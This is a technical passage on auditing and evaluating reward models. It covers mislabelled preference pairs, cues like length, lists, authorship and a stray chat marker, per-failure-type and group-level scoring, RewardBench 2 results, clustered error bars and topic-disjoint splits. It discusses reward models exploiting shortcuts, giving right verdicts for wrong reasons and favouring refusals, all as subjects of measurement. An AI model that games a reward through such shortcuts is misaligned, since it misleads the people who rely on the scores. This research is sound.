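Those percentages need some caution because strong models both flagged the suspect labels and confirmed which were wrong. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 make the final decision by combining the judgements of several strong models. If the models share a bias towards flattery, a correctly labelled flattery pair would look mislabelled at both steps. This matters a great deal for planted failures, because a failure that fools all the strongest models produces the same pattern as a wrong label. The indicator is very good for choosing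 which pairs a person should read first, but it is a poor basis for deleting pairs automatically.

Reading the flagged questions by hand turned up three common causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The rule that made the label | A format check, an older AI judge or a planted error determines the winner, although the other response answers the prompt better |
| Errors from an earlier dataset | A benchmark copies questions and their wrong labels, sometimes into many variants |
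| No single best answer | The options are duplicates, nearly equal, or depend on a convention |

One example in MT-Bench-Hard, part of RewardBench, has a prompt about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the one marked as worse gives sensible advice about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel attribute the label to a judge's preference for longer text.

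A reward model that often agrees with wrong labels may have seen related data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models, but its answers alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### Why accuracy reveals bad labels slowly

Wu also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of HH-RLHF's training pairs, from 0% to 50%, and trained reward models built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the results. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa still scored above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. But its average margin halved with only about 16% of labels swapped, compared with about 33% for Gemma.

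The Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. If judges prefer the better response with probability p, and a random share e of the labels is then swapped, the training data show a preference of

p′ = (1 − 2e)p + e

This stays above one half whenever p does, as long as e is below 50%. The best-fitting margin, log [p′ / (1 − p′)], therefore keeps its sign while it shrinks. For p = 0.95:

| Labels swapped | Preference in the data | Best-fitting margin | Verdict |
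|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | Correct |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | Correct |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | Correct |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Tie |

With unlimited data, accuracy wouldn't fall before 50%. Real datasets are finite, so some of the smaller margins get the wrong sign.

The damage does show up when the reward model has to select responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had the damaged reward models pick the best, and scored their selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were swapped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

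Swapping labels also strengthened the reward model's use of length as a shortcut. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half the labels turns them into pure noise, but the resulting model's ranking still partly followed length.

Random label swaps are a mild case, though. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins. Wrong labels are probably concentrated in close pairs, where rewriters and judges are most likely to make mistakes. Deleting the disputed pairs is therefore risky, and so is keeping them all unread. They deserve most of the human checking time.

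Bad labels in the test set are a separate problem, because they lower the score of a good reward model directly. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own errors, a model with true accuracy A gets a measured accuracy of

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. If only the omission pairs contain wrong labels, the reward model will seem worse at judging omissions than it is.

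### A stray marker in the rejected responses

A dataset with good labels can still contain cues that give the answer away. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a cue in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular training set. In every pair from one source, which made up about 30% of the dataset, the rejected response contained a marker that normally opens a turn in a chat transcript, and the chosen response did not. A rule that looked only for this marker and guessed on all other pairs would get about 65% of the labels right, 30% from the marker and 35% from guessing.

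Deleting the marker would not have been enough, because the chosen responses from this source also typically had one turn of conversation, while the rejected ones had several. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the whole source, which was mainly mathematics and code, and replaced it in their training mix with 18,000 pairs on those subjects from two other datasets.

Nobody put that marker there as a test, so a search for cues should start with the raw text. Counting which words, symbols and line breaks occur more often on one side of the preference pairs takes minutes and would have caught the marker.

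### Authorship and the fixed chosen response

A more common cue is the writer's identity. Verhoeven and colleagues, who used 25 training runs to find which pairs reward models memorise, also looked for features that predict memorisation. They annotated each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and added the datasets' records about users and models. They then trained a small network on this information to predict the reward models' performance on each pair, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

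In PRISM, which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of people's preferences, and the reward models tended to favour responses from the models that people favoured. This helped except when a usually popular model wrote the worse response. The reward models handled these exceptions moderately well if the training data included such cases, but much worse otherwise. In Community, one model wrote all four responses to each message, so authorship couldn't help predict which one people preferred. There, the reward models picked up on a group of users from the second wave of recruitment.

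These are associations. The estimates for unseen pairs are also noisy, because each pair was left out of only five training runs. A smaller repeat with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

A fixed chosen response makes the authorship cue much stronger. Suppose a reward model can recognise only who wrote each response, and writer A's responses are preferred to writer B's in a share q of their comparisons. The best-fitting reward bonus for A is log [q / (1 − q)], which has no upper limit if A wrote every chosen response and B wrote every rejected one, as in Olmo 3's preference data. Adding more failure types then only adds more pairs that the model can rank correctly from authorship alone.

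Editing the chosen response reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the editor may leave traces. If Gemini has edited every rejected response and no chosen one, signs of its editing identify the rejected response. Bharadwaj and colleagues got around this with a method called RATE. A language model first rewrites a response to add the unwanted feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions form the pair, so both carry traces of the editing. For the Suez group, the same model would add the flattery and then remove it, and the cleaned version would be the chosen response. But each failure type would then have a slightly different chosen response, which weakens the comparison between types.

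### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to measure five cues, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o made one version of each answer longer, more list-like, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained on a version of the Skywork data, and the three commercial language models.

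The reward models preferred the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. They disagreed least on lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a feature is not always a fault.

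The training data seems to explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the formula for authorship, an imbalance of 65.5% justifies a bonus of only 0.64, but even a tiny bonus decides the verdict every time if two responses differ in nothing else. These imbalances could therefore have caused much larger preferences. The 89.5% shows a consistent preference for lists, not necessarily a strong one, and a large difference in quality could still outweigh it in ordinary pairs.

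To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on pairs in which the rejected version had more of the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores held up.

Reward models that write out their reasons can take the same shortcuts. In *RIGHTDIFF*, a reward model lists the differences between two responses before it picks one. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts raised its RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong evidence from 11.5% to 21.6%. Adding a reward for finding the right differences cut this share to 5.1%. A language model assessed the evidence, and the added reward trained the reward model on much the same measure,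 so the drop is partly expected and less informative than the earlier rise.

### Four tests for cues

The simplest test is to train a classifier on length and format alone. A logistic regression predicts the chosen response in each pair from differences in word count, sentence length, punctuation, headings and list items. All the pairs in a group have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier can memorise the chosen response. If it scores well above 50% on new prompts, length and format give away part of the answer.

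Ma and colleagues ran a version of this test. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another used five measures of length and style. They scored between 61% and 65%, which the researchers take as evidence that style can't reliably separate the responses. This interpretation is rather generous. The description suggests that the classifiers judged one response at a time. If so, and if their scores roughly follow a bell curve, comparing the two responses in a pair would raise 65% to about 71%, which is as good as most of the reward models on this benchmark. The existing reward models had no chance to learn these cues, so their results may still be sound, but a reward model trained on pairs made the same way could learn them easily.

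A stronger test gives a classifier the full text of both responses but hides the prompt. The accuracy to expect depends on the failure type. An answer about eggs is off-topic if the question was about canals, but the classifier can't see the question, so its accuracy on off-topic answers should be close to 50%. The same is true of many responses that ignore an instruction. The classifier can detect flattery and refusals without the prompt, and it can detect a wrong date if its training covered the relevant history. High accuracy on these types doesn't by itself prove that there is a problem, but if it stays high after the sentence containing the failure is deleted, something else must be giving the answer away.

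If the test finds a cue in responses whose ranking should depend on the prompt, the best remedy is to make each response the preferred one in one pair and the rejected one in another, as with the Suez and Panama answers.

Paraphrasing both responses tests for cues in the wording. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every response with the same meaning but different words and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that they weren't relying much on exact phrases. (The accuracies on the original responses don't quite match the main results, however. One reward model has 62.0% in this test and an average of about 68.5% there, a larger gap than any change from paraphrasing.)

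Paraphrasing leaves length and the choice of content mostly intact, so it can't rule out cues from either. It can also remove the failure that a response was meant to contain. For example, a language model might correct the canal's opening date from 1896 to 1869, or cut the excessive praise. If accuracy drops after paraphrasing, someone should check the labels again before attributing the drop to the reward model.

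The last test, RM-Bench, varies content and style separately. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each good response and each flawed one appears in three styles: short, longer in plain text, and longer with headings and lists. Every good version is compared with every flawed version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In this invented example, the reward model gives 0.6 points for correct content, 1 point for length, and another 0.5 for formatting. Each cell shows the good response's margin over the flawed one.

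| Chosen response | Against short | Against long | Against long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Long | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Long and formatted | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The three cells on the diagonal compare responses in the same style, so only the content matters. The model gets all three comparisons right below the diagonal, where the good response also has the fancier style, but only one of three above it, where the flawed response has the fancier style. Benchmark users call these three groups the Normal, Easy and Hard settings, respectively. The nine margins average 0.6, which equals the value of the content, because every style advantage appears once in each direction. The model's overall accuracy of 78% would not show how easily style misleads it.

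According to Land and Bikel, forcing the good answers in the Hard setting to be short can make them so much less useful that a detailed answer with a small planted error is arguably better. If so, some of the poor accuracy on Hard reflects doubtful labels rather than a preference for style. A developer who builds such a matrix should have people check the short good answers against the long flawed ones, where the labels are most likely to be wrong.

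### Remedies, and what balancing can't remove

Each cue needs its own remedy, and most remedies can do some harm.

| Cue | Remedy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stray markers, or a different number of turns | Clean both sides, or drop the source | Whole subjects may disappear |
| Authorship | Have one model rewrite both responses | The rewriting may repair the failure |
| Length | Add the opposite failure, or match lengths | Added text may bring a new failure |
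| Lists and headings | Use the same format on both sides, or every combination | Short versions may lose content |
| Jargon and vagueness | Add pairs in which the version with more of them loses | The model may mark down technical terms that experts need |
| Wording of refusals | Add prompts where declining is right | The matched prompts may differ in other ways |

Another way to address style cues is to include pairs labelled as ties, as Crome does. After each repair, the developer has to run the tests again, because removing one cue often leaves another that the first had masked. In the Skywork source, the remaining cue would have been the number of turns.

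Some cues are part of the failure and can't be removed without introducing another change. An answer that leaves out the year is shorter than the same answer with the year. If a writer adds another sentence to match the lengths, the response has padding as well as an omission. The length-balanced legal data had a similar problem, since lengthening the needless refusals turned them into unsupported answers.

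The developer can still stop length from predicting the winner overall by including as many padding pairs as omission pairs. But length still predicts the winner perfectly within each type, so a reward model could in principle learn to tell the types apart by other cues and apply the right length rule to each.

Some of the omission pairs should therefore have a rejected response longer than the chosen one. For example, a 60-word answer about the digging of the canal that never mentions a year could be paired with the one-sentence answer that does. The two answers in such a pair differ in much more than the omission, but a reward model that ranks both kinds of omission pair correctly can't be relying on length alone.

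## Scoring a reward model by failure type

A reward model can have high overall pairwise accuracy and still fail on one type of pair. Pair groups allow four better measures, and the last column of the table applies them to the Suez Canal group.

| Measure | How to compute it | Suez Canal group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each failure type | Share of that type's pairs with a positive margin | Wrong on padding, right on the other three |
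| Lowest accuracy | The smallest of those shares | Padding |
| Spread of margins | Median and percentiles for each type | From −0.3 to 3.0 |
| All-beaten share | Share of groups in which the chosen response outscores every rejected one | Group failed |

The reward model scores the good answer above three of the four bad ones, so pairwise accuracy is 75%. The group still fails because the padded answer outscores the good one, and best-of-N selection among these five responses would return the padded answer. The all-beaten share is the success rate of that selection across groups.

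### How far the measures can diverge

Suppose a reward model gets 90% of the pairs right for each of four failure types. In 1,000 groups, each with one pair per type, it makes 100 errors per type, or 400 in total. The share of groups in which it gets all four pairs right depends on how those errors are spread over the groups.

| Where the errors fall | Failed groups | All-beaten share |
|---|---|---|
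| All in the same 100 groups | 100 | 90% |
| Independently of each other | 344 | 65.6% |
| Never two in one group | 400 | 60% |

The middle figure is 0.9⁴. For any error rates e₁ to e₄,

1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) ≤ all-beaten share ≤ lowest accuracy for any type

Real reward models probably exceed the figure expected from independent errors, because a low score for the chosen response makes errors more likely in all four of its pairs. If the share of prompts where the chosen response wins all four pairs is close to the lowest accuracy, most of the errors come from the same prompts, and reading those prompts is the quickest way to find out why.

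Accuracies of 97%, 97%, 97% and 69% also average 90%, but the all-beaten share can't then exceed 69%.

A model that scores at random gets an all-beaten share of 20%, since each of the five responses is equally likely to score highest. With three rejected responses instead of four, it would get 25%. Adding another failure type can lower the share but never raise it, so shares are comparable only between datasets with the same number of rejected responses.

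The distribution of margins shows how many correct verdicts are narrow. Raw margins are hard to compare between reward models because one model's scores may run from −1 to 1 and another's from −20 to 20. Dividing each model's margins by the standard deviation of its scores helps.

Another option is to turn the scores in a group into probabilities:

P(response i is the best) = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_k), with k running over all the responses

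In the Suez group, this gives the good answer a probability of 30% and the padded one 41%. If a reward model is well calibrated, responses it gives 30% are the best about 30% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares such probabilities with the results on RewardBench 2. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, but the rankings by calibration and accuracy differed enough for a model to do well on one and not the other.

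### Counting groups instead of pairs

The pairs in a group share a prompt and a chosen response, so their results tend to agree, even if a reward model scores each response at random. In that case, the chosen response beats any two of the rejected ones with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent pairs, and the correlation between the two results is 1/3. Hard prompts and oddly worded chosen responses would increase this correlation.

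For groups of m pairs with a within-group correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four pairs per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 400 pairs give as much information as 160 independent pairs. At 90% accuracy, this widens the 95% confidence interval from ±2.9 points to ±4.6.

The developer doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that takes the correlation from the data:

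clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of pairs, s is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The sum runs over every ordered combination of two different pairs in the same group. A combination adds to the error if both verdicts are right or both are wrong, and reduces it if they differ. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

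Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to cluster standard errors should depend on how the study was designed. A developer who samples prompts and then writes four bad responses to each should cluster by prompt. If several prompts share one question, as in the legal data, clustering by question is better.

Accuracy for a single failure type and the all-beaten share need no correction for grouping, because each group contributes only one observation to each. But both rest on few observations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with small clustered datasets even the version adjusted for clustering was too narrow. If all 20 verdicts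 are correct, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, runs from 84% to 100%.

The lowest of several measured accuracies also tends to fall below the model's true accuracy on that type. If the true accuracy is 90% on all four types, with 100 pairs each and independent errors, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%. Before concluding that padding is a special weakness, the developer should test the model on new padding pairs.

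Correlation within groups makes the overall accuracy less certain, but it makes comparisons between failure types more precise. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same algebra applies to two failure types:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B )

If a reward model scores 90% on flattery and 80% on padding across 100 pair groups, the standard errors are 3 and 4 points. The standard error of the difference would be 5 points if each type had separate prompts, but it is only 3.6 points in pair groups where results on the two types have a correlation of 0.5. The smaller error makes the ten-point gap fairly convincing instead of borderline.

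### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the main public benchmark with several rejected responses per prompt. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

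| Domain | Prompts | What the rejected responses do | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors, some natural and some planted | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach a wrong answer | Majority vote among model answers, then by hand |
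| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request that the model should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different question | By hand, but only the method of producing them |
| Ties | 102 | Give a wrong answer where several are right | By hand |

About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked a chatbot and agreed to share. The first RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests of language models, so a reward model could seem to predict results on those tests well partly because it had seen the same material. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts with some help from AI models.

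The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring right answers. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.0 and brown 1.5 passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between red and green is 1.0 and the gap between green and brown is only 0.5. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would push a language model towards always answering "red".

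Unlike in a set of pair groups, the three rejected responses to a prompt in *RewardBench 2* all fail in the same way, and each domain has its own prompts. A low score on instruction following may therefore mean that the failure is hard to detect or that the prompts are hard, and comparing scores across domains doesn't separate the two. In the safety domain, the correct response always declines, at least partly, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well there. No other domain is designed to expose needless refusals.

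### Scores and the 20-point drop

Here are four of the leading models at the time of publication, with scores in per cent.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
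| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and QRM-Gemma-2-27B are less than three points apart on average but almost 25 points apart on instruction following. The instruction-following test has 160 prompts, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ±7.6 points, and the gap between QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Claude Opus 4 on that test could be due to chance. The Skywork model's lead warrants some caution because that model agreed unusually often with wrong labels in Land and Bikel's audit.

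Domain scores also help with choosing training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. Their average scores were almost equal, at 69.4% and 70.5%, but the model trained on Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on Focus, while the one trained on Skywork scored 62.5% and 92.3%. A model trained on both datasets scored 74.3% on factuality and 90.7% on Focus, close to the better score in each domain.

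Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which compares each chosen response with three rejected ones instead of one. A reward model that is right on 90% of separate pairs would rank the chosen response above all three 73% of the time if its errors were independent, so it could lose 17 points even if the data were no harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5% in the four-way test but 90.1% in Lai, Huang and colleagues' *R-Align* (2026), which presents the benchmark as pairs. The prompting and averaging may differ too, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

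### Predicting the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it will work in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, code, general knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and test results was 0.87. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the most predictive, and Focus and Ties were among the least.

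All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice among them mattered little. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where good selection makes a large difference.

The rank correlation between *RewardBench 2* scores and best-of-N results may also be lower in specialised fields. In *PRMB*'s counselling dialogues it was 0.63 (p ≈ 0.067), compared with 0.70 for *PRMB*'s own scores. The p-values imply that only about nine reward models were tested, too few to show which benchmark predicts better. The best-of-N responses were also scored by their similarity to a reference counsellor's wording, a rather crude measure of good counselling.

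In reinforcement learning, the relation mostly does not hold. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models fall into four groups.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-N | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
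| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies very poor reward models, which the researchers made by reversing preference labels. Above a score of about 50, it no longer predicts how much a reward model will improve a language model in training. The best trained language model scored 60.7, with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark, while the three highest-scoring reward models produced almost no improvement. Those three were also the best at best-of-N selection, so their weak training results weren't due to poor ranking of answers. They were built on a differently trained branch of the Llama family from the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers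 to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model.

They found the same pattern with RM-Bench and the first RewardBench, so a different accuracy benchmark would not have solved the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a series of reasoning models, also found that higher scores on the first RewardBench didn't always lead to better results after reinforcement learning. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, whereas training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much steadier.

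*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the language model's current average, so overrating a bad response does little harm if its score is still below that average. Errors on responses that the language model almost never writes also matter little. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, by keeping the language model from converging on that response before it produces a better one.

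Their measure starts from the all-beaten share but forgives the harmless errors. A group passes if

highest rejected score < max( chosen score, average score of the language model's own responses )

In the Suez group, the padded answer scores 2.3. If the language model's usual answers to that question average 2.5, training will discourage the padded answer anyway, and the group passes. If they average 1.0, the group still fails.

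Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than the plain all-beaten share, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Per-type scores remain useful for finding what a reward model gets wrong, but they can't replace a trial run of reinforcement learning.

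### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

All these measures count verdicts, and a reward model can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. An ordinary reward model gives only a number, so evaluators have to infer its reasons from the pattern of its errors. A generative reward model writes an explanation before its verdict, and a judge can check that explanation.

Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly ranks the sympathetic reply above the clinical one, but its explanation gives that reply's bullet points as the reason. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model's explanation contained the same decisive point.

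The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B judged 87.9% and 88.5% of the *RewardBench 2* pairs correctly, but gave the wrong reason for 20.1% and 36.7% of those correct verdicts. When Lai and colleagues used each to train the same language model, the reward rose in both cases. The language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its test results collapsed with RRM-32B.

Across all the reward models the researchers used to train a language model, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.38 with the language model's later performance. The share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 1.7%, in a test where it also wrote the reference explanations and did the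 judging.

Pairwise judging is especially prone to this problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that language models rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, but often pick the right response in a pair while giving a flawed critique. A judge has only two responses to choose from, so it will pick the right one half the time even if its reason is irrelevant. Pair groups make this kind of luck less likely. For example, a rule that prefers the shorter response gets the Suez padding and flattery pairs right, but it gets the refusal pair wrong because the refusal is shorter than the good answer, and it can't distinguish 1869 from 1896 because they are the same length.

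*RIGHTDIFF* tries to correct the reasons behind a reward model's verdicts directly, by training the model to list the differences between two responses before judging them. The model marks which differences matter, turns those into criteria, applies the criteria to both responses and then gives a verdict. To produce training examples, Chen and colleagues had a larger language model go through the same steps, but showed it only the prompt and the list of differences while it wrote the criteria, so it couldn't easily invent criteria to justify preferring one response.

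The reward model then went through reinforcement learning with

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / K)

where K is the number of points in the reference explanation and each match score lies between 0 and 1. If the reference has four points and the model matches two fully and one by half, a correct verdict earns 2.5 / 4 ≈ 0.63 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each claim can match only one reference point, which stops a vague statement from matching several. Only the first K claims count. Without that limit, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

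The best evidence for the method is accuracy on RM-Bench, because it doesn't depend on a language model to judge the reasons. Rewarding only correct verdicts lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8%, even though accuracy on the easier RewardBench rose. The full reward raised RM-Bench accuracy to 76.1%. On another set of pairs, where human annotators had agreed on the preference, training on verdicts alone cut the share of reference reasons the model found from 68.3% to 54.1%. The full reward raised that share to 79.6%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that training on verdicts alone reduced agreement with human reasons, and that adding a reward for the reasons raised it from 25% to 37%.

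The practical gains are smaller. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on preferences from their 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the language model won 56.4% of comparisons with an early GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test. A model trained on preferences from a Skywork reward model won 55.1%. The claim that their reward model beats leading commercial judges is based on comparisons with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and the tests didn't include *RewardBench 2*.

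A correct explanation also doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the verdict, but pair groups allow a direct check. If a reward model's stated reason for rejecting the Suez answer is the wrong date, correcting the date should remove its preference for the other response. If that preference stays just as strong, the date wasn't the reason.

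## Keeping training and evaluation topics apart

A reward model's accuracy on a failure type is not very informative if much of the test material also appeared in its training data. Pair groups make this problem worse than usual because the pairs in a group share chosen responses as well as prompts and topics.

A preference dataset might have 50 topics, such as canals, cooking and tax law, with 10 prompts per topic. Each prompt has one chosen response and four rejected ones with different failures, which makes 500 groups of four pairs, or 2,000 pairs in total. If a developer trains a reward model on 80% of the pairs and tests it on the other 20%, its score depends heavily on how they pick that 20%.

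### Splitting by pair, prompt or topic

The weakest method is to shuffle all 2,000 pairs and set 400 aside. A test pair's chosen response is then new to the reward model only if the other three pairs in its group also landed in the test set. The probability of that is

(399 / 1999) × (398 / 1998) × (397 / 1997) ≈ 0.008

About 99% of the test pairs therefore have a chosen response that also occurs in training. Reward models memorise training pairs. A model that recognised these responses and guessed on the remaining pairs would score 99.6% without being able to detect any failures.

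A prompt-level split puts all the pairs for a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so recognising chosen responses from training no longer helps. But with 400 prompts in the training set and 100 in the test set, on average seven of the other nine prompts on a test prompt's topic are in the training set, with 29 pairs between them. The probability that none of the nine is in the training set is less than one in two million.

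Training prompts that share a topic with test prompts can leak facts. If a training pair labels 1869 as a better answer than 1896 for the year the Suez Canal opened, the model learns the date, which helps it with a test prompt about the canal's age in 1900. Shared topics can also leak vocabulary. If one expert wrote all the good answers about canals and often mentioned tonnage, the model can learn to favour answers that contain that word.

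The usual verdict for a topic can also leak from training into evaluation. If declining is always best for prompts about lock-picking and answering is always best for prompts about canals, the reward model can learn one rule per topic without judging each prompt.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found a leak of this kind. They trained a reward model to judge whether a translation of a word problem into formal logic was faithful, then tested it with only the problem visible. An early version still scored faithful translations above unfaithful ones 75% of the time, because some problems tend to produce good translations and others bad ones. Some of the test problems also appeared in training, which may have raised the score. After further training on correct translations that a small edit had broken, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. In a preference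 pair, both responses have the same prompt, so the model can't pick the better one from the prompt alone, but it can still use the prompt to choose which habit to apply.

A topic-disjoint split puts 40 whole topics in the training set and the other 10 in the test set. This still gives 1,600 training pairs and 400 test pairs, so the stricter split doesn't reduce the amount of data. However, the test topics are new only to the preference training. The language model underlying the reward model was almost certainly already trained on text about topics such as the Suez Canal.

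### Holding out failures, writers and rewriting prompts

Keeping training and evaluation topics separate still tests the reward model on failure types it has trained on. To test it on padding as a new failure type, the developer leaves all padding pairs out of training. This divides the 2,000 pairs into four blocks, according to whether the topic is held out and whether the failure is padding.

| | Wrong facts, flattery and refusals | Padding |
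|---|---|---|
| 40 training topics | 1,200 pairs, used for training | 400 pairs |
| 10 test topics | 300 pairs | 100 pairs |

Reserving two prompts in each training topic allows a fairer test of a new failure on familiar topics. Otherwise, the model will have seen the chosen responses in all 400 padding pairs on those topics during training. The reserved prompts provide 80 padding pairs and 240 others for testing, and 960 pairs remain for training.

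Developers can also hold out the generating model and the rewriting prompt, but this quickly shrinks the dataset. Suppose three models wrote equal shares of the rejected responses, each using three rewriting prompts equally often. Holding out one model and one prompt, along with 10 topics and one failure type, leaves 533 pairs for training and 11 for testing. Writing new test responses is better. A model and a rewriting prompt not used for the training data would need to produce only 400 responses to cover the 100 test prompts.

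The table shows what a test pair typically has in common with the training data under each split.

| Split | Chosen text | Topic's facts, vocabulary and usual verdict | Failure type | Writer and rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
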